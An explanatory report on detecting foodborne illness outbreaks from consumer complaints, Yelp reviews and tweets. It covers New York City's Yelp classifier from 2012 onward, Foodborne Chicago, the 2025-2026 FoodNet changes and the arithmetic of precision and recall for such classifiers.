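# Language models and consumer complaints as an early warning of foodborne illness

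## How foodborne outbreaks are found and what complaints add

Foodborne illness is sickness from food or drink that carries bacteria, viruses, parasites or toxins. It usually causes vomiting or diarrhoea, and most people recover at home. *Recent Use of Novel Data Streams During Foodborne Illness Cluster Investigations* (Bazaco, Carstens and colleagues, 2025), a review from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cites estimates that one person in six in the United States gets a foodborne illness each year, at a cost of $77.7 billion. Health departments try to spot groups of these illnesses early enough to pull a product from the shelves or fix problems in a kitchen before more people get sick.

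Since 2012, some departments have also searched restaurant reviews, social media posts and complaint websites for people who say that food made them ill. Software flags possible reports and a person checks them. The early programs were small models trained on labelled examples. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested large language models on the same task. How much these searches can add depends on what ordinary surveillance misses.

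An outbreak is two or more similar illnesses that investigators trace to a common food or place, though health departments set their own detailed criteria. Two strangers who ate at the same restaurant on the same evening and fell ill in the same way a day later are much better evidence of a problem there than two people from one household, who share most of their meals and can infect each other. Most foodborne illnesses are never linked to an outbreak. Epidemiologists call these cases sporadic, though Bazaco and colleagues note that some may belong to outbreaks that weak surveillance missed.

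*Evaluation of a Statewide Foodborne Illness Complaint Surveillance System in Minnesota* (Li, Smith and colleagues, 2010) describes two ways of detecting an outbreak. Either someone notices similar illnesses among people with a common exposure, or a laboratory identifies a cluster of patients with the same pathogen.

### The laboratory route

The laboratory route starts when a sick person sees a doctor. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a pyramid, explained in its *About FoodNet*, to show the steps from exposure to a reported case. Some people exposed to a pathogen fall ill, some of those seek care, and some of those give a specimen. A laboratory tests some of the specimens for the pathogen, identifies it in some of them, and reports the confirmed cases to the health department. Cases can drop out at any step, but most do so early in the process.

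*Review GIDE* (Laurence, Harris and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK Health Security Agency, cites an estimate of 2.4 million cases of foodborne illness a year in Britain. Only about 10% of people with gastrointestinal illness seek medical attention. If that rate holds for foodborne cases, about 240,000 people a year see a doctor, and the number of confirmed cases must be smaller still, because those patients must also be asked for a stool sample. In the United States the share who seek care is similar, at 16.9% of people with an acute gastrointestinal illness in the most recent federal population survey that Bazaco and colleagues cite.

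The cases that do reach public health laboratories provide strong evidence. Laboratories compare the genomes of bacteria from different patients, and PulseNet, the national laboratory network, can link cases in different states, which no restaurant complaint line could do. But this process is slow. According to Bazaco and colleagues, public health officials usually learn of a new illness after two to four weeks, and sometimes later. The process also works best for a fixed list of well-known pathogens. Norovirus, the most common cause of foodborne illness in the United States, is not on the list of diseases whose individual cases states report nationally. Many clinics also now use quick tests that identify a pathogen without growing it. These tests catch more cases but leave the laboratory with no living sample to sequence.

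### The complaint route

CDC's *Using Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems as an Effective Tool for Surveillance* describes a complaint system as a telephone hotline or web-based form through which the public reports suspected food poisoning. New York City's 311 line is one example. Staff write down the symptoms, when they began, and what the person ate and where, then look for another complaint that matches. The process doesn't require a doctor's visit, a diagnosis, or a known pathogen.

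The standard evidence for the value of complaints is a 2010 survey. According to the guidelines of the Council to Improve Foodborne Outbreak Response (CIFOR), the researchers drew a random sample of 500 local health departments, stratified by population served, and 307 answered. Some 81% of departments ran a complaint system. In *Complaint-Based Surveillance for Food-borne Illness in the United States*, Li, Shah and Hedberg (2011) reported that complaints were the most common way to detect outbreaks and that the median department credited them with 69% of the outbreaks it had found in the previous year. State health departments in Minnesota and Rhode Island assessed their own systems and put the share at 79% and 80%.

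The 69% is a median across departments, so a county that found one outbreak counts as much as a neighbour that found ten, and the figure is not the share of all American outbreaks that complaints reveal. The departments also decided for themselves which outbreaks to credit to complaints. Most important, the figure covers only outbreaks that were found. Nobody knows how many went unnoticed, so 69% cannot be the share of true outbreaks that complaints catch.

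Li and colleagues also found that departments with higher complaint rates had higher outbreak rates, with a correlation of 0.38. They concluded that getting the public to report more could help departments find more outbreaks. They may be right, but the correlation accounts for about 14% of the variation between departments, and it would also appear if places with more outbreaks simply received more complaints. The survey therefore gives only modest support to searching online reviews, which is also done in the hope that more reports will lead to more outbreaks being found.

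Complaint systems also miss cases. Harris, Wong and colleagues point out in *Availability of Foodborne Illness Reporting Mechanisms for the Public* that few people report foodborne illness, even though complaints lead inspectors to more serious violations than scheduled inspections do. In the 2010 survey, 75% of departments could take a complaint by email, but only 40% had a web form. Most kept no electronic database of complaints, which makes it harder to link complaints made on different days. Bazaco and colleagues describe a national patchwork of separate complaint systems, where a signal appears only if enough complaints about the same thing reach the same system.

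### Why people blame the wrong meal

The incubation period, the time between eating contaminated food and the first symptom, complicates both routes and varies widely. The toxin of *Staphylococcus aureus* can cause vomiting within half an hour and nearly always does so within eight hours. Norovirus takes roughly 12 to 48 hours, and *Salmonella* takes six hours to six days. *Cyclospora*, a parasite usually caught from raw produce, often takes a week and sometimes two.

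A person with norovirus has eaten four or five meals that could have caused it, and a person with *Salmonella* about seventeen. People tend to suspect the last meal or the one that tasted odd, which is often the wrong one unless a fast-acting toxin caused the illness. Researchers working with search data later measured how often people blame the wrong restaurant. Investigators compare patients' meal histories to find the source. One patient's list of seventeen meals is close to useless, but if eight patients out of ten list the same salad bar, it stands out. Follow-up is important because an online review typically names one restaurant and leaves out the other meals.

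The incubation period also affects which outbreaks complaints can reveal. Bazaco and colleagues judge that online reports are most likely to reveal incidents with a rapid onset or unusual symptoms, and more likely to reveal those involving branded products than loose produce. Dinner guests who all start vomiting before midnight will suspect the meal, probably correctly, but someone who falls ill ten days after eating shredded lettuce in a taco has no reason to suspect the taco.

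### Official surveillance in 2025 and 2026

The lettuce example comes from a real outbreak. *Experts Set Record Straight on FoodNet, CDC Cuts* (Henderson, 2026), which carries running updates, reports that the CDC received reports of 19,595 laboratory-confirmed *Cyclospora* infections acquired in the United States between 1 May and 31 August 2026, compared with 1,180 in the same months of 2025. Investigators tied 12,883 cases in 21 states to iceberg lettuce from Mexico before the CDC declared that outbreak over on 11 September. Thousands of other cases had no link to it, according to *US officials declare an end to record-setting cyclospora outbreak* (Stobbe, 2026), and investigators still did not know how the parasite got into the lettuce. Doctors often have to request the *Cyclospora* test specifically. By the time an investigator calls, the patient has forgotten much of what they ate and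 the food is gone.

Several Democratic politicians blamed a federal cut to the Foodborne Diseases Active Surveillance Network (FoodNet), a joint program of federal agencies and ten state health departments. Its staff routinely contact more than 700 clinical laboratories to collect reports of every confirmed infection in their area. FoodNet had followed eight pathogens, but since 1 July 2025 it has required reports on only two, *Salmonella* and Shiga toxin-producing *E. coli*. Reporting became optional for *Campylobacter*, *Cyclospora*, *Listeria*, *Shigella*, *Vibrio* and *Yersinia*, according to CIDRAP's *CDC cuts back foodborne illness surveillance program*.

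Blaming the change to FoodNet was mostly a mistake. The food safety experts whom FactCheck.org interviewed for *Democrats Overstate Role of Monitoring Program Change in Parasitic Outbreak* (2026) mostly agreed that it had little direct effect. FoodNet covers about 16% of the US population, and none of the five states where investigators first identified the lettuce outbreak takes part in it, though the outbreak later reached Georgia and Tennessee, which do. FoodNet was also not designed to detect outbreaks. The CDC does that through PulseNet and the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System, which gathers case reports from the states, and the agency says it has not changed how it detects outbreaks through them. The change was not strictly a budget cut either. FoodNet's funding had stayed at $5 to $6 million a year for a decade while salaries and laboratory costs rose, according to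 Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Industry coalition letter to congress* (2026).

FoodNet measures whether foodborne illness is rising or falling, and it will do this less well now that tracking some pathogens is optional. In November 2026, *Researchers find little if any progress toward reducing foodborne illness* (Beach, 2026) described a federal study that relied mainly on FoodNet data. The study found that *Campylobacter* infections had risen from 16.2 to 20.6 per 100,000 people since the 2016–2018 baseline. *Campylobacter* is now one of the optional pathogens, so the next such comparison will use less data.

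Staff and money for investigations are a more direct worry. Joel Barratt, who used to lead the CDC laboratory that tests samples for parasites during outbreaks, told reporters that the unit had lost eight people and had three left. The White House denied that formal layoffs had affected the unit. Craig Hedberg, one of the three researchers behind the 2010 survey, said that federal cuts had clearly reduced the capacity to respond, but that it was hard to say by how much. KFF Health News' *Cyclospora Boosts Fears That Worse Foodborne Outbreaks Are Ahead* reported similar alarm among food safety leaders across the country. Part of the CDC's food safety money goes to state health departments, where it pays for the epidemiology and laboratory work that solves outbreaks, according to Food Safety Magazine. The administration has proposed a $33 million increase for the 2027 fiscal year.

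The FoodNet change does not by itself make complaints more necessary, because it did not remove any system that warns of outbreaks. Reduced staffing plausibly does, since an early tip is more useful to a stretched department, but that department can also follow up fewer tips. A program that doubles the number of complaints an epidemiologist must review may not help if most of them are wrong.

### Programs that read text, and how to score them

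Departments and researchers use three kinds of tool to find reports of illness in text, and often combine them. A keyword filter keeps any text that contains a listed word or phrase, such as "sick", "vomit" or "food poisoning". It is easy to run but crude, because it keeps a review from a diner who was "sick of waiting" and misses one from a diner who "spent the night on the bathroom floor". A trained classifier is a model fitted to thousands of texts that people have labelled as illness reports or not. It can weigh patterns of words, but it needs those labels and does only the task they define. A prompted language model is a large general model that receives its instructions in ordinary words, with few or no labelled examples, so changing its task means rewriting the instructions rather than labelling new texts. Laurence and colleagues first ran a keyword filter over a public collection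 of Yelp reviews, which kept fewer than 1% of them, and then compared a trained classifier with several prompted models on a sample of the reviews it kept.

Human annotators read the 3,069 reviews in that sample and marked 1,148 as describing a gastrointestinal illness. Suppose a program then flags 1,200 of the 3,069 reviews for a human to check. The row totals below are real, but the split between the columns is invented.

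| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness report | 1,050 | 98 | 1,148 |
| No illness report | 150 | 1,771 | 1,921 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,869 | 3,069 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 1,050 out of 1,200, or 87.5%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the program catches, here 1,050 out of 1,148, or 91.5%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 89.4%. It gives a missed report the same weight as a false flag. A health department might give missed reports more weight, because a false flag takes only a few minutes to read, while a missed report might let an outbreak go undetected.

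Some studies report a micro-F1 score, which pools the counts for all labels before calculating. With two labels, "illness" and "no illness", each error is a false positive for one label and a false negative for the other, so the score equals accuracy, which here is 91.9% (2,821 correct decisions out of 3,069). A micro-F1 score can therefore be higher than the same program's F1 score for illness reports.

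Precision also depends on how rare the target is, so a figure from a filtered sample does not carry over to an unfiltered stream. In this filtered sample, 37% of the reviews are illness reports. Suppose the share in an unfiltered stream were one in a thousand and the program made errors at the same rates. Out of 100,000 reviews, it would catch about 91 of the 100 illness reports and wrongly flag about 7,800 other reviews, for a precision near 1%. In practice it would do better, because most ordinary reviews mention nothing like illness and are easy to rule out.

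### Sensitive to what?

The 91.5% above is sensitivity to *illness reports*, the share of existing reports that are caught. Sensitivity to *illnesses* is much lower because it counts everyone who got sick, and the great majority of them never write anything. If one sick diner in a hundred posts a review, a program that catches 90% of illness reports catches 0.9% of illnesses, and a perfect program catches 1%.

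Sensitivity to *outbreaks* is a separate measure, because an outbreak can be detected from only a few of its cases. Suppose a department notices an outbreak once it receives two separate reports about the same restaurant, and each sick diner independently has a one-in-a-hundred chance of posting. For an outbreak of 30 people, a program with 90% sensitivity to illness reports would supply those two reports about 3.0% of the time, and a perfect program 3.6%. For an outbreak of 200 people, the chances are 54% and 60%. If one diner in twenty posted, the 90% program's chance for the 30-person outbreak would rise to 39%. These numbers are only illustrative, and a single review describing a whole party falling ill could be enough on its own. But they suggest that the size of the outbreak and people's willingness to post matter far more than the last few points of a classifier's sensitivity.

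Even then, the two reports only give an investigator a place to start. Someone has to contact the people who wrote them, find out what else they ate, and show that the illnesses are linked. The complaint line will already have caught some of the outbreaks found this way. The closest practical measure of what the software adds is the number of outbreaks that the department would otherwise have missed.

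## New York City reads Yelp reviews, 2012 to the present

In 2012 and 2013, New York City's health department used a program that read restaurant reviews to find three outbreaks that nobody had reported. The idea came from an earlier investigation of an outbreak at a restaurant, when staff noticed that customers had described their illnesses on Yelp, a website for reviews of local businesses, without telling the department. Computer scientists at Columbia University joined the project in January 2012 (Elhadad, Gravano and colleagues, *Information Extraction from Social Media for Public Health*), and in April Yelp began to send a private feed of its New York restaurant reviews. The feed contained only reviews that were already public on the website, but in a form that a program could read easily. *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases* (Harrison, Jorder and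 colleagues, 2014) reported the results of a nine-month pilot.

### How the program scored a review

The Columbia team trained several text classifiers on earlier reviews. An epidemiologist checked their output by hand, and the most accurate ones went into the software. From 1 July 2012 to 31 March 2013, the program gave every new review a score between 0 and 1 on each of three criteria:

- The review uses "sick", "vomit", "diarrhea" or "food poisoning" in a context that suggests foodborne illness.
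- Two or more people fell ill.
- At least ten hours passed between the meal and the first symptoms.

The program then averaged the three scores and flagged any review with an average of 0.5 or more. A review could therefore fail one criterion and still be flagged. For example, a review that scored 0.9 for its keywords, 0.7 for the number of people ill and 0 for the incubation period would average 0.53, so an epidemiologist would read it. If a solo diner plainly described a night of vomiting but didn't mention when it began, the review might score 1.0, 0.1 and 0.2, and nobody would read it because its average would be only 0.43.

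Harrison and colleagues kept the criteria narrow so that a flagged review was more likely to be a real case. They chose ten hours because most foodborne illness comes from organisms that take at least that long to cause symptoms, not from fast-acting toxins. The rule therefore counted against reviews from people poisoned by a toxin, who are the most likely to blame the right meal. There is still a reason for the rule, because a short gap can also mean that the reviewer blamed the wrong meal. Someone with norovirus who starts vomiting three hours after dinner almost certainly caught it before dinner. Harrison and colleagues acknowledged that the program probably missed some toxin cases.

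### From 893 flags to three outbreaks

The program scored about 294,000 reviews. The table follows them through the pilot.

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews scored | about 294,000 | |
| Flagged by the program | 893 | 0.3% |
| Consistent with foodborne illness | 499 | 56% |
| Recent, or with no date given | 468 | 94% |
| Needed further investigation | 129 | 28% |
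| Reviewer completed an interview | 27 | 21% |
| Outbreak identified | 3 | 11% |

An epidemiologist read all 893 flagged reviews and judged that 499 described something consistent with foodborne illness, a precision of 56%. The other 394 contained a keyword but described no illness, as in "I didn't get sick at all after my meal". This precision is decent for a first attempt, and the epidemiologist had only about 23 short reviews to read each week.

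The department then set aside 31 reviews of meals eaten more than four weeks earlier, which left 468. It dropped another 339 because only one person had fallen ill. It kept single cases of scombroid poisoning, which comes from badly chilled fish, and of severe neurological symptoms, which can mean botulism, because one such patient is enough to justify a call. Staff also looked for restaurants with several reviews describing recent illness within one week. In the end, 129 reviews needed follow-up.

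Follow-up was hard because the department had no telephone numbers or email addresses for the reviewers. It opened a Yelp account and sent private messages, which reviewers could see only after logging in. They then had to supply a phone number and agree to talk, and 27 did. The department contacted reviewers to arrange interviews a median of eight days after their reviews, partly because the program received new reviews only once a week. That is faster than the laboratory route, which usually takes two to four weeks, but long enough for the contaminated food to be gone.

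Interviewers asked about the restaurant visit, the size of the party, the symptoms, and everything the person had eaten in the three days before falling ill. Three days is longer than the incubation period of norovirus but only half the maximum for *Salmonella*, so interviewers could have missed an earlier meal that caused a *Salmonella* infection.

To open an outbreak investigation, the department considered whether more than one person was ill, whether they lived in different households, whether they had shared any other suspect meal, and whether they had fallen ill at similar times. Three of the 27 interviews met its standard:

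- In December 2012, seven people in a party of nine fell ill, probably from a house salad.
- In January 2013, three in a party of five fell ill, probably from shrimp and lobster cannelloni.
- In March 2013, all six people in a party fell ill, probably from macaroni and cheese spring rolls.

These outbreaks included 16 illnesses in total, none of which the department had heard about before. Each outbreak consisted of a single party of friends or relatives who had already connected their illnesses themselves, and the program found it because one of them wrote a review. At its best, a complaint system is supposed to connect strangers who ate at the same restaurant, but the program found none of these outbreaks that way.

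The epidemiological evidence that these were outbreaks is reasonable. Seven people from different households who eat together once and then fall ill at about the same time very likely share a source. But investigators could not obtain any laboratory results, so nobody knows what made these people ill, and the suspected dishes were identified from what diners remembered. Inspectors found violations at all three restaurants, including bare-hand contact with ready-to-eat food at two of them. These findings add limited support, because inspectors find violations in many kitchens and the pilot had no comparison group of restaurants without sick reviewers.

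The reviews also did not prompt all three inspections. An inspector had visited the cannelloni restaurant on a routine round two days after the meal and found mouse activity and live roaches. The three reviews went up two to five days after the meals, so that visit took place on or before the day the review appeared. The pilot therefore led to two new environmental investigations. CDC's *This restaurant made me sick!*, a public summary of the project, rightly says only that the department "potentially prevented further illnesses".

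The largest avoidable loss in the table came after the software had finished, when 102 reviewers were not interviewed. One in nine completed interviews uncovered an outbreak, so at the same rate, interviewing the other 102 would have uncovered about 11 more. The real number would probably have been lower, since people whose friends also fell ill may be more willing to reply. Even so, getting more reviewers to answer looks like a better way to find outbreaks than improving the classifier. The department partly shared this view and planned to offer an electronic survey in place of the phone call.

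Harrison and colleagues warned that the work needed substantial resources, though they did not count the hours. As a rough measure, finding three outbreaks required staff to read 893 reviews, message about 420 people, interview 27 of them, and carry out two restaurant investigations, in addition to the programming at Columbia. A large city can staff this work, but a county with one epidemiologist might not be able to. The researchers suggested that an online form for reporting illness, like the one Utah already had, could be more practical for some departments, though fewer people might use it.

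### Illness reports that never reached 311

The department compared the 468 recent reviews with complaints to the city's 311 service. Only 15 of the illnesses in the reviews, or 3%, had also been reported to 311.

Only 3% of the illness incidents that the program found on Yelp had also been reported to the city, so nearly everything it found was new to the department. The figure does not directly measure how much foodborne illness goes unreported, but people often misquote it. Science News Explores' *Computers mine online reviews for signs of food poisoning*, for example, took it to mean that people had reported only three in every 100 cases of foodborne illness to the city.

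The small overlap probably has two causes. The first is that some reviewers do not know about 311. The department sent messages about the service to 290 reviewers whose cases it was not pursuing, and 32 replied. Of those, 25 said they had not known about it or would keep it in mind for the future. They were 78% of the people who replied but only 9% of those who got the message, so this is weak evidence about reviewers in general. The second cause, suggested by CDC, is that different populations use the two systems. *Yelp Helps Identify Food-borne Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Rosa, 2018) quotes a similar point from Columbia's press release, that younger people are less likely to report foodborne illness through traditional channels.

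The same 15 matches can be used to estimate roughly how many sick diners write reviews. The 311 service received about 3,000 food poisoning complaints a year, so perhaps 2,250 during the pilot. If 15 of those people also wrote a review that the program flagged, the share is about 0.7%, or one in 150. That is close to the one in a hundred assumed in the earlier example of outbreak detection. The estimate is crude because it leaves out reviews that the program missed and assumes that people who complain to 311 are as likely to post on Yelp as other sick diners. If CDC is right about separate populations, the true share among sick diners is higher, but it would have to be many times higher for most small outbreaks to produce two separate reviews.

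Yelp reviews compared reasonably well with telephone complaints in the share of reports linked to an outbreak. About 1% of 311 complaints were linked to one, compared with three of the 468 recent reviews in the pilot (0.6%), even though the department was able to interview only 27 of the people who wrote those reviews.

### Retraining on reviews that the old classifier had chosen

The prototype stayed in use after the pilot. According to Elhadad and colleagues, Yelp moved from weekly to daily feeds, and the software began to combine its scores for each restaurant into a ranked list with the reviews attached. Epidemiologists continued to label the reviews it flagged, and after several years they had labelled 13,526. Effland, Lawson and colleagues (2018) used these to train a replacement, described in *Discovering Foodborne Illness in Online Restaurant Reviews*.

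The old classifier had chosen all 13,526 labelled reviews, which made them a biased sample for training a new model. A model trained only on these reviews would learn to tell real illness reports from the old classifier's false alarms. Its training data would include almost none of the ordinary reviews, about things like slow service or good noodles, that make up nearly all of Yelp, and none of the illness reports that the old classifier had missed.

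Testing has the same problem, and there it is easier to overlook. If the only labelled reviews are ones the old classifier flagged, the test set contains none of the reports that classifier missed, so a new model isn't penalized for missing them too. Its measured recall could be close to 100% even if it missed half the illness reports on Yelp.

To correct for the bias, the researchers drew a sample of 1,000 reviews that the system had not flagged and nobody had looked at. They had epidemiologists label the sample, then used a formula to combine the results with those for the flagged reviews. Thomas Effland, then a doctoral student at Columbia, explained this method, which the researchers called bias adjustment, to Rosa. They also adjusted the training data by adding unflagged reviews to the biased set.

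The team built classifiers to decide whether a review described anyone with foodborne illness and whether it described several people with it. The best model for both tasks was logistic regression, a simple, old method that gives each word or phrase a weight and turns the total into a probability. Route Fifty's *Finding food poisoning cases via Yelp reviews* (2018) quotes the team as saying that the program breaks the text into words and phrases of up to three consecutive words and counts them.

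The F1 score was 87% for finding anyone ill and 66% for finding several people ill. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score of 87% means that neither can be below 77%. With a score of 66%, either could be as low as 49%.

Most of the errors came from phrases longer than the three words the model processes at a time. In "none of the four of us got sick", "none" comes seven words before "sick". The clues to how many people got sick are often even farther apart. A reviewer may write that her husband was up all night and, two sentences later, that she wasn't much better, without using a word like "both" or "we". This is probably why the second task was so much harder.

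The second classifier's weak result on that task mostly worsens the order in which epidemiologists read the reviews. They read every flagged review, so if the first classifier catches one, they can quickly see how many people fell ill. The number of people ill is still the more valuable fact for finding outbreaks, since the pilot used it to decide which reviews to pursue.

### How to estimate the reports that a classifier misses

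The calculation behind bias-adjusted recall is short:

recall = true flags ÷ (true flags + unflagged reviews × share positive in the sample)

"True flags" are the flagged reviews that a person confirmed as illness reports. The second term in the brackets estimates the illness reports that the program missed. Each review in the sample stands for many that nobody read. If the sample has 1,000 of 293,000 unflagged reviews, each one stands for 293.

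The pilot did not measure recall, but its counts can be used to illustrate the formula. Of the 294,000 reviews, 893 were flagged, 499 of them correctly, and 293,107 were not flagged. If an epidemiologist had read 1,000 of the unflagged reviews and found one illness report, the estimated number of missed reports would be 293,107 × 0.001, or about 293. Estimated recall would then be 499 ÷ (499 + 293), or 63%.

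A single review in the sample moves the estimate from 100% to 63% because illness reports are so rare. The program had flagged 499 real illness reports out of 294,000 reviews, or 0.17%. If even a tiny fraction of the remaining reviews were reports it had missed, there would be about as many missed reports as flagged ones.

Recall would remain uncertain even if a sample of 1,000 unflagged reviews contained no illness reports. If the true share of illness reports among unflagged reviews is *p*, the chance of finding none in 1,000 draws is (1 − *p*)^1000, or about e^(−1000*p*). That chance falls to 5% when 1000*p* is about 3. By this "rule of three", a true rate as high as 3/*n* is still plausible after zero cases in *n* draws. Here, a rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean about 879 missed reports, so recall could be as low as 499 ÷ (499 + 879), or 36%.

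| Illness reports in the sample of 1,000 | Estimated recall | Range consistent with the sample (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 36% to 100% |
| 1 | 63% | 23% to 98% |

A sample of 1,000 can therefore reveal a terrible classifier but is too small to reliably confirm a good one. To be confident that the pilot's recall was at least 90%, an epidemiologist would have had to read nearly 16,000 unflagged reviews and find no illness reports. That is about 18 times as many reviews as staff read in the entire nine months. It would take less reading to sample more heavily among reviews that scored just below the cut-off, where most of the misses probably are, and weight the results accordingly.

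The same arithmetic affects the scores of 87% and 66%. Effland and colleagues were right to include unflagged reviews, and their figures are more reliable than any taken from flagged reviews alone. But the estimate of missed reports depends on very few positive examples, so small differences between models on this measure are weak evidence that one model is better.

Low recall in the pilot would also have been partly intended. The recall formula counts an unflagged review from one person who got sick two hours after lunch as a miss, but the three criteria were designed to give such a review a low score. That is a fault only if the department would have acted on the review.

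### Complaints rose much more than outbreaks

Between July 2012 and May 2017 the system identified 8,523 complaints of foodborne illness and 10 outbreaks. These results came from the prototype, because the retrained classifiers were ready for use only at the end of that period. The 10 outbreaks include the three from the pilot, so the system identified seven more in the following four years or so.

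Yelp raised the number of complaints by about 44%. Route Fifty put the total from all sources at about 28,000, which leaves roughly 19,500 from sources other than Yelp, mainly 311. Mary Bassett, the city's health commissioner at the time, gave a similar figure of nearly 45% in Columbia Magazine's *Yelp if You've Got Food Poisoning*. Illness reports from Yelp also rose from about 13 a week in the pilot to an average of 34. More reviews on Yelp, a looser filter or both could explain that rise.

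The 44% increase in complaints brought only about 7% more outbreaks. The ten outbreaks found in just under five years come to about two a year, and Elhadad and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the city learned of about 30 restaurant outbreaks annually. The comparison is rough, since the 30 comes from one point in the period and the definition of an outbreak may have shifted. Vasudha Reddy, an epidemiologist at the department, explained the work to Route Fifty, which reported the definition as two or more cases within 30 days of each other among people who ate at the same restaurant. That is looser than the pilot's approach, which also considered whether people came from separate households and fell ill at similar times. A looser definition should make outbreaks easier to find, so it doesn't explain why there were so few.

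Several things might explain why Yelp reviews revealed few outbreaks that the department didn't already know about. Most Yelp reports in the pilot described one sick person, which is not an outbreak unless somebody else reports the same restaurant. Only 21% of the reviewers the department messaged replied. Many reviewers surely blamed the wrong meal. Larger outbreaks also tend to produce telephone calls, so the department would have heard about those anyway. Nobody has published figures that would separate these causes, but the low response rate is a strong candidate.

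The official announcement, carried in Medical Xpress' *Health Department IDs 10 outbreaks of foodborne illness using Yelp reviews* (2018), presented the ten outbreaks as found solely through the system. Other accounts, including Effland's own remarks to Rosa, say more loosely that the system "helped" to find them. If the announcement is accurate, ten is a direct count of the outbreaks the department would have missed without the software. That makes it a better measure of success than the 8,523 complaints or the F1 score, though it is a modest number for a city with about 24,000 restaurants.

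Reading the reviews was still worthwhile, because it cost little by the standards of public health and each outbreak it found was a chance to correct a kitchen that was making people ill. Reddy said that her team set aside time every day to go through what the algorithm produced, which a busy department would be unlikely to do for years if it thought the work was worthless. But she also said that 311 remained the preferred way to report illness, and it still supplied most of the complaints.

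### The system since 2018

The Columbia team later replaced logistic regression with a small neural network that also marks the sentences about illness. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano had developed it on the department's labelled reviews in *Weakly Supervised Attention Networks for Fine-Grained Opinion Mining and Public Health* (2019). The network is a trained classifier, not a prompted language model.

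The system was still running in the autumn of 2025. The latest public account of it at work is *Investigating the Association Between Text-Based Indications of Foodborne Illness from Yelp Reviews* (Shaveet, Su and colleagues, October 2025), which describes it in the present tense. The team retrieves Yelp reviews every day, the neural network gives each one a probability, and those above a set threshold go to the health department for evaluation. The system probably continued into 2026, since the arrangement had by then lasted 13 years, but the paper is too early to confirm this.

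The data are still Yelp reviews of New York restaurants, delivered through a private interface. Around 2017 the team had also begun to add tweets, but Effland told Rosa that this was difficult because tweets are short, often name no restaurant, and are hard to place in a particular city. The accounts from 2024 and 2025 mention only Yelp. In *Detecting Foodborne Illness Complaints in Multiple Languages Using English Annotations Only*, Liu, Karamanolakis and colleagues (2020) noted that the systems health departments then used could process only English. Missing complaints written in Chinese, for example, is an obvious gap in New York. Liu and colleagues built experimental classifiers for six other languages, including Spanish and Chinese.

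The project's recent publications study patterns in the scores and do not update the count of outbreaks. Shaveet, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Seasonality Patterns in 311-Reported Foodborne Illness Cases*, looked for seasonal changes in Yelp and 311 reports from 2022 and 2023. Infections with *Salmonella*, *Campylobacter* and Shiga toxin-producing *E. coli* peak in late July across the United States, so a good signal of those illnesses ought to rise in summer. Neither source did. The correlation between the day's temperature and its average Yelp score was −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and temperatures were no different on days with many 311 complaints than on days with few.

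The flat pattern is a little discouraging, but the official complaint line had it too, so it doesn't count against Yelp in particular. One likely reason is norovirus, which caused 46% of restaurant outbreaks in the United States between 1998 and 2013 and is most common in winter. Its winter peak could cancel out the summer peak of other illnesses. The average score can also miss changes, because it reflects how strongly a day's reviews resemble illness reports and can stay level while their number doubles. The 2025 paper compared the scores with restaurant inspections and found almost no relationship across neighbourhoods. It also describes a plan to test the network against newer language models adapted to the same task.

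Outside New York, Los Angeles County came closest to adopting the system. Sharon Balter, who had worked on the New York pilot, moved to the county's public health department in 2017, and in early 2018 the Columbia team was discussing extending the software to other cities. The project's web page, Columbia University's *Adaptive Information Extraction from Social Media for Actionable Inferences in Public Health*, acknowledges Yelp for its feed of reviews from New York and Los Angeles County, and lists Balter and two of her county colleagues as collaborators.

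The page, last updated in February 2024, reports no complaints, interviews or outbreaks from Los Angeles. In 2020, Liu and colleagues named Chicago, Nevada, New York City and St. Louis as examples of health departments with working classifiers. The project's papers from 2024 and 2025 use only New York data. The county may have tried the software without publishing anything, but there is no public record of the collaboration going beyond access to the reviews.

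## Inspectors sent on the strength of tweets and searches, 2013 to 2018

New York tested its Yelp program by interviewing people who had fallen ill. Between 2013 and 2018, health departments in Chicago, Las Vegas and St. Louis checked other kinds of online leads more quickly, by sending inspectors to the restaurants and recording any food code violations. Most of the leads came from Twitter (now X), and one system used Google searches. An inspection doesn't depend on a sick person answering a message, and departments already carry out thousands of inspections, so there are plenty of results to compare. The test's weakness is that a kitchen can break the rules without making anyone ill.

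### Chicago answers tweets with a complaint form

The Chicago Department of Public Health and its civic partners launched Foodborne Chicago in March 2013. Its software collected tweets from the Chicago area that contained the words "food poisoning", and a trained classifier picked out the ones that seemed to describe a real case. Staff read those tweets and replied with sympathy and a link to a complaint form. Completed forms went into the city's 311 system, and the health department decided which restaurants to inspect.

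The keyword filter was narrow on purpose. Raed Mansour, who worked on the project at the health department, explained in Meat+Poultry's *Foodborne illness in the age of Twitter* that words like "vomit" or "diarrhea" would bring in tweets about other types of illness. As a result, the software missed any tweet that described the symptoms without naming the cause.

*Health Department Use of Social Media to Identify Foodborne Illness* (Harris, Mansour and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first ten months. The software found 2,241 tweets, staff replied to 270 of them, and people submitted 193 forms. Staff could link only 30 tweets to a form, or 11% of those that got a reply. Anyone could fill in the form on the project's website, so some of the other forms may have come from people who never received a reply. Others may have come from people who read a reply and visited the website later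 without clicking the link.

Still, the tweets were probably not the main source of complaints. Smart Chicago Collaborative's *Foodborne Chicago Affected by Twitter Geocoding Issue* reports that a problem with Twitter's location search drastically cut the number of tweets reaching the software at the end of November 2014, yet people kept submitting more forms. Much of the project's success may have come from giving the city a convenient web form and some publicity.

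The forms named 179 restaurants, and inspectors made unannounced visits to 133 of them. Harris and colleagues compared the results with those of 1,808 inspections that followed other complaints in the same period. They do not mention any attempt to hide the source of a complaint from the inspectors.

| Inspection result | Foodborne Chicago | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical or serious violation | 37.6% | 37.2% |
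| At least one critical violation | 20.3% | 16.4% |
| At least one serious violation | 21.8% | 27.8% |
| Food kept at an unsafe temperature | 13.5% | 8.2% |
| Poor control of rodents and insects (serious) | 6.0% | 14.3% |
| Failed the inspection | 15.8% | 25.8% |

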